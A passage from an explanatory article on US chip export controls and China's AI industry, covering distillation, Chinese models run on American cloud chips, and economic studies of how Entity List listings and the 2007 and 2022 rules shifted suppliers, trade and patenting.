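Efficiency doesn't remove the disadvantage, because American companies can read the same published methods and apply them with far more chips. Cheaper models also attract more users, who need computing power too, as Moonshot discovered within three days. And low figures for a final training run leave out the experiments before it. Huxiu recounts that Kimi's researchers were shocked when the American researcher Nathan Lambert told them, half-jokingly, that an ordinary OpenAI researcher might have several thousand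 H100s' worth of computing power to work with.

Part of the efficiency also comes from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers and avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce them. IFP considers this one of the main reasons the gap is so small. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. The next month, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible, according to a report by The Information that Parekh relayed. The estimate covered only the loss of distillation and was made before BIS restricted rented chips.

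Chinese developers can also save computing power by letting foreign companies run their models. Moonshot has been working with American cloud companies that would run its open model Kimi K3 on their own chips and share the revenue. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread in this way. Estimates of China's computing power do not include this capacity. It can reduce Moonshot's cost of serving foreign customers, but Moonshot still has to find the chips to train K4.

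## What studies show about cause and effect

Chinese chip suppliers have grown quickly since October 2022, but this doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth. In the same years the state raised its largest chip fund yet, and the AI boom increased demand for chips and the machines that make them. Naura and Cambricon would probably have sold more in 2025 than in 2022 even if BIS had issued no new rules.

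Comparing one company before and after a rule doesn't show what the rule caused. Huawei's research spending rose by 59 per cent in four years, from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before its listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. That rise isn't clear evidence of a response to American pressure, because spending had grown faster before the listing, by 70 per cent in the three years to 2018.

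### Comparing companies that a rule hit with those it missed

Economists usually deal with this by comparing two groups over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example, in which BIS puts some Chinese companies on the Entity List and leaves similar ones off it:

| Invented figures | Chinese suppliers per company before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
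| Listed companies | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Similar unlisted companies | 10 | 15 | +5 |

8 − 5 = 3

The unlisted companies gained five Chinese suppliers each, perhaps because of subsidies or the AI boom. The listed companies gained eight each but would presumably have gained about five anyway, so the estimated effect of the listing is three suppliers per company.

This method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. For example, if the state gives extra subsidies to listed companies, the estimated effect of the listing will include the effect of those subsidies.

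The estimate can also be too low. Some unlisted companies may switch to Chinese suppliers because they fear that BIS will list them next. The five suppliers that the method subtracts would then include part of the controls' effect. This is a concern for chips because YMTC began removing its American suppliers more than three years before BIS listed it.

### American suppliers and their listed customers

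*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is one of the most detailed studies of this kind. It uses a commercial database of suppliers and their customers to identify American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two narrower lists. It then compares these companies with other American exporters to China, of similar size and in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The listed customers come from many industries, including telecoms and transport equipment, so the results are not specific to chips.

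The American suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper puts that fall at 60 to 68 per cent, but this seems to be a slip, because the conversion in its own footnote gives about 40 per cent:

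e^(−0.523) − 1 ≈ −0.41

The suppliers did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue fell more than 8 per cent and their employment nearly 7 per cent relative to the comparison group, though their investment held up. Their share prices fell 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers in the share-price sample. It is less clear that such losses hurt American research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no effect of the recent chip controls on innovation.

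The listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers more easily. They formed 49 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than the comparison group would suggest. Their total number of suppliers barely changed, so Chinese suppliers mostly replaced American ones. This is good evidence that a listing moves business to Chinese suppliers.

The comparison is looser for the Chinese companies, though, because Crosignani and colleagues grouped them only by how many customers they had, while they matched the American suppliers by industry and size. Many of the listed companies were in telecoms and electronics, where the state was already pressing buyers to choose Chinese products, so some of the increase may come from that pressure. The study also counts relationships without measuring their value, so a company that sells cleaning fluid counts as much as one that sells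 etching machines.

Chinese suppliers didn't get all of the lost business. Revenue at companies in allied countries that already sold to the listed customers rose by 14 to 17 per cent relative to similar companies.

### Machines from Europe and Japan

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a larger shift towards foreign suppliers in chipmaking equipment. It examined trade instead of individual companies, using monthly exports of 32 chip-related products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It covered four rounds of US rules that applied to sales to all of China, and left out the Entity List.

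They used a difference-in-differences method with one more comparison. They compared exports of a restricted product to China with exports of the same product to other countries, to account for a worldwide boom in a product such as etching machines. They also compared the restricted exports to China with exports of unrestricted chip-related products to China, to account for China buying more of everything.

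American chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent on the preferred estimate, though the statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak. American equipment exports showed no clear change. Equipment exports to China from the other economies rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year, from their average before the rules.

| Exporter | Estimated change in equipment exports to China |
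|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The estimates for South Korea and Malaysia were too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The 66 per cent estimate held up in several checks. Exports of restricted and unrestricted products had moved together before the rules, and adding all other traded goods to the comparison made little difference. But the estimate fell to about 37 per cent when Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader families of products. This check matters most because a Chinese factory with new state money would have bought more machines whatever BIS did. Bonnet and colleagues could not completely separate the effect of the rules from changes in demand, because a rule on one product and a surge in China's demand for that same product look alike in trade data.

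Some of the increase was probably stockpiling. The effect took about eight months to build up and was much larger after the rules of late 2023 than after those of October 2022. By late 2023 the Netherlands and Japan were introducing their own restrictions, which gave Chinese factories a reason to buy early. Equipment exports to South-East Asia also rose, by about half as much, and some of those machines may have gone on to China.

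The trade categories also combine advanced machines with ordinary ones. Much of the equipment Europe and Japan sold was not prohibited by any rule, and American sales of the most advanced tools could have fallen without the fall being visible in the category totals.

Some of the extra orders for European and Japanese machines might otherwise have gone to Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, but the study doesn't measure those companies' growth.

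Other economies' chip exports to China followed a different course. They rose slightly after a new rule, but by the tenth month they were about 36 per cent lower than the comparison would predict. This may be because BIS can restrict foreign chips made with American technology, or because Chinese foundries were producing more. Bonnet and colleagues report no lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but they had only a simple time series for this, and factories planned years earlier were opening at the same time.

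### A rule from 2007

The best evidence that controls can encourage Chinese research comes from a 2007 rule, which predates the Big Fund. The rule required American exporters to get a licence from BIS for certain civilian products if they knew, or should have known, that the products were for military use in China. Many exporters avoided the risk by not selling. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported the dropped ones.

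The first group's imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90 per cent relative to the second group's. Its total imports of those products fell by 55 per cent, so it did not find enough foreign replacements. Its research spending rose by 49 per cent and its patent applications by 41 per cent. The patents covered many subjects, not only substitutes for the restricted products, and private companies accounted for most of the increase.

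Chinese companies that supplied the restricted products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361 per cent, which sounds enormous but amounts to 0.07 extra patents per supplier per year:

0.07 ÷ 3.61 ≈ 0.02

A hundred such suppliers would, between them, have gone from about two related patents a year to about nine. That is still a large increase for a group that had hardly patented in the field, and it is what the acceleration case predicts for companies such as AMEC. But tax records of who supplied whom were available only from 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume the same relationships had existed since 2000. Some suppliers may have won their customers after 2007 because they had become more inventive.

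When BIS chose the 18 products, it considered how easily Chinese buyers could get them elsewhere, so the companies that had imported them may already have differed from other companies. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Sales fell by 3.4 per cent at the companies that lost their imports.

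It's uncertain how far this applies to the present controls. In 2007, companies that lost American products mostly didn't replace them with imports from other countries, but after 2022 chip factories could buy more machines from Europe and Japan. If being cut off is what encourages research, tighter rules in allied countries, of the kind McGuire wants, could hold China's factories back more and also push its toolmakers to do more research.

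### Disagreement over the Entity List

Studies of the companies that BIS listed reach conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, compares the patents of listed companies with those of similar unlisted ones. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) covers companies on China's stock exchanges. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts. It was written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research mainly for the US government. All three, like Hayakawa and Yang's study, cover companies in many industries.

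| Study | Companies or years covered | Effect of being listed |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Companies listed 2013–2019 | Patents down 10%, or 14% after adjusting for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017–2022 | Patents and research spending up |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | No clear change in research spending, assets down |
| Albertson and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36% |

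Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Several earlier studies found a rise in listed companies' research intensity, which is research spending as a share of assets or sales. This can rise without any extra research. If a company spends 10 million yuan a year on research and its assets shrink from 100 million to 80 million, its research intensity rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the earlier results.

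One study finds more patents after BIS lists companies and another finds fewer, and the difference may come from which companies are in each sample. The whole fall that Cao and colleagues found came from companies that had worked with American inventors before being listed. These companies did less joint work with Americans afterward. Companies without such partners showed no fall, and on some measures they patented more. A sample with few American partnerships could therefore show an increase even if both studies were right.

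Cao and colleagues also looked at unlisted companies in related fields. Those in fields that built on the listed companies' technology patented less, while those in fields that the listed companies had drawn on patented somewhat more. The increase, in a study that otherwise finds harm, resembles what happened to suppliers after 2007.

The MITRE figures show severe damage, but they may exaggerate the loss to China. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new company under another name, which would look like a collapse in revenue even if the same engineers were doing the same work. Their finding that listed companies usually survive may also be overstated, because they included only those with at least three years of accounts after the listing, which leaves out any that failed sooner.

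### From companies to the whole industry

Even a perfect comparison of listed and unlisted companies can produce a large estimated loss for the listed ones when China as a whole has lost nothing, because sales may simply move between them. Suppose a listed company and an unlisted rival each have sales of 100, and the listing moves 20 from the first to the second. The listed company falls to 80 and the rival rises to 120, so the comparison shows a gap of 40, but their combined sales are still 200.

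Subsidies complicate the results further. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies under the strictest licensing policy got more government support after BIS listed them, but the timing doesn't show whether the listing caused the support. If it did, the support is part of the controls' effect, and those who argue that the controls accelerated China's chip industry are right to count what it achieved. If Beijing had already decided to pay, the studies attribute the results of Chinese policy to the controls.

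Patents are a poor measure of progress in chipmaking. Cao and colleagues adjusted for quality by counting how often later patents cited each one within three years, which is better than simply counting patents. But much of what AMEC and Piotech learned at YMTC was presumably how to keep a machine accurate through thousands of wafers, which could raise a factory's yield without producing any patents. A company that wants to impress officials can also file more patents without inventing anything important.

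Despite their disagreements, most of these studies suggest that the controls harm Chinese companies that lose access to American products and help some of the Chinese companies that could supply them instead. Huawei's lost phone business and YMTC's wasted wafers fit this pattern. The studies support the weak acceleration claim fairly well, because business moves to Chinese suppliers. They also support one part of the strong claim, that suppliers sometimes do research they would not otherwise have done.

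The studies don't show that China has more chipmaking capability than it would have had without the controls. None of them measures yields, process nodes or the quality of Chinese machines, and that claim is mostly about the long run. Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years after the 2007 rule, but the trade data of Bonnet and colleagues end less than two years after the October 2022 rules. If Castro and Triolo are right that the gains come after a decade or more, these studies would have recorded the harm and missed most of the gains, but their results would look much the same if the gains never came.
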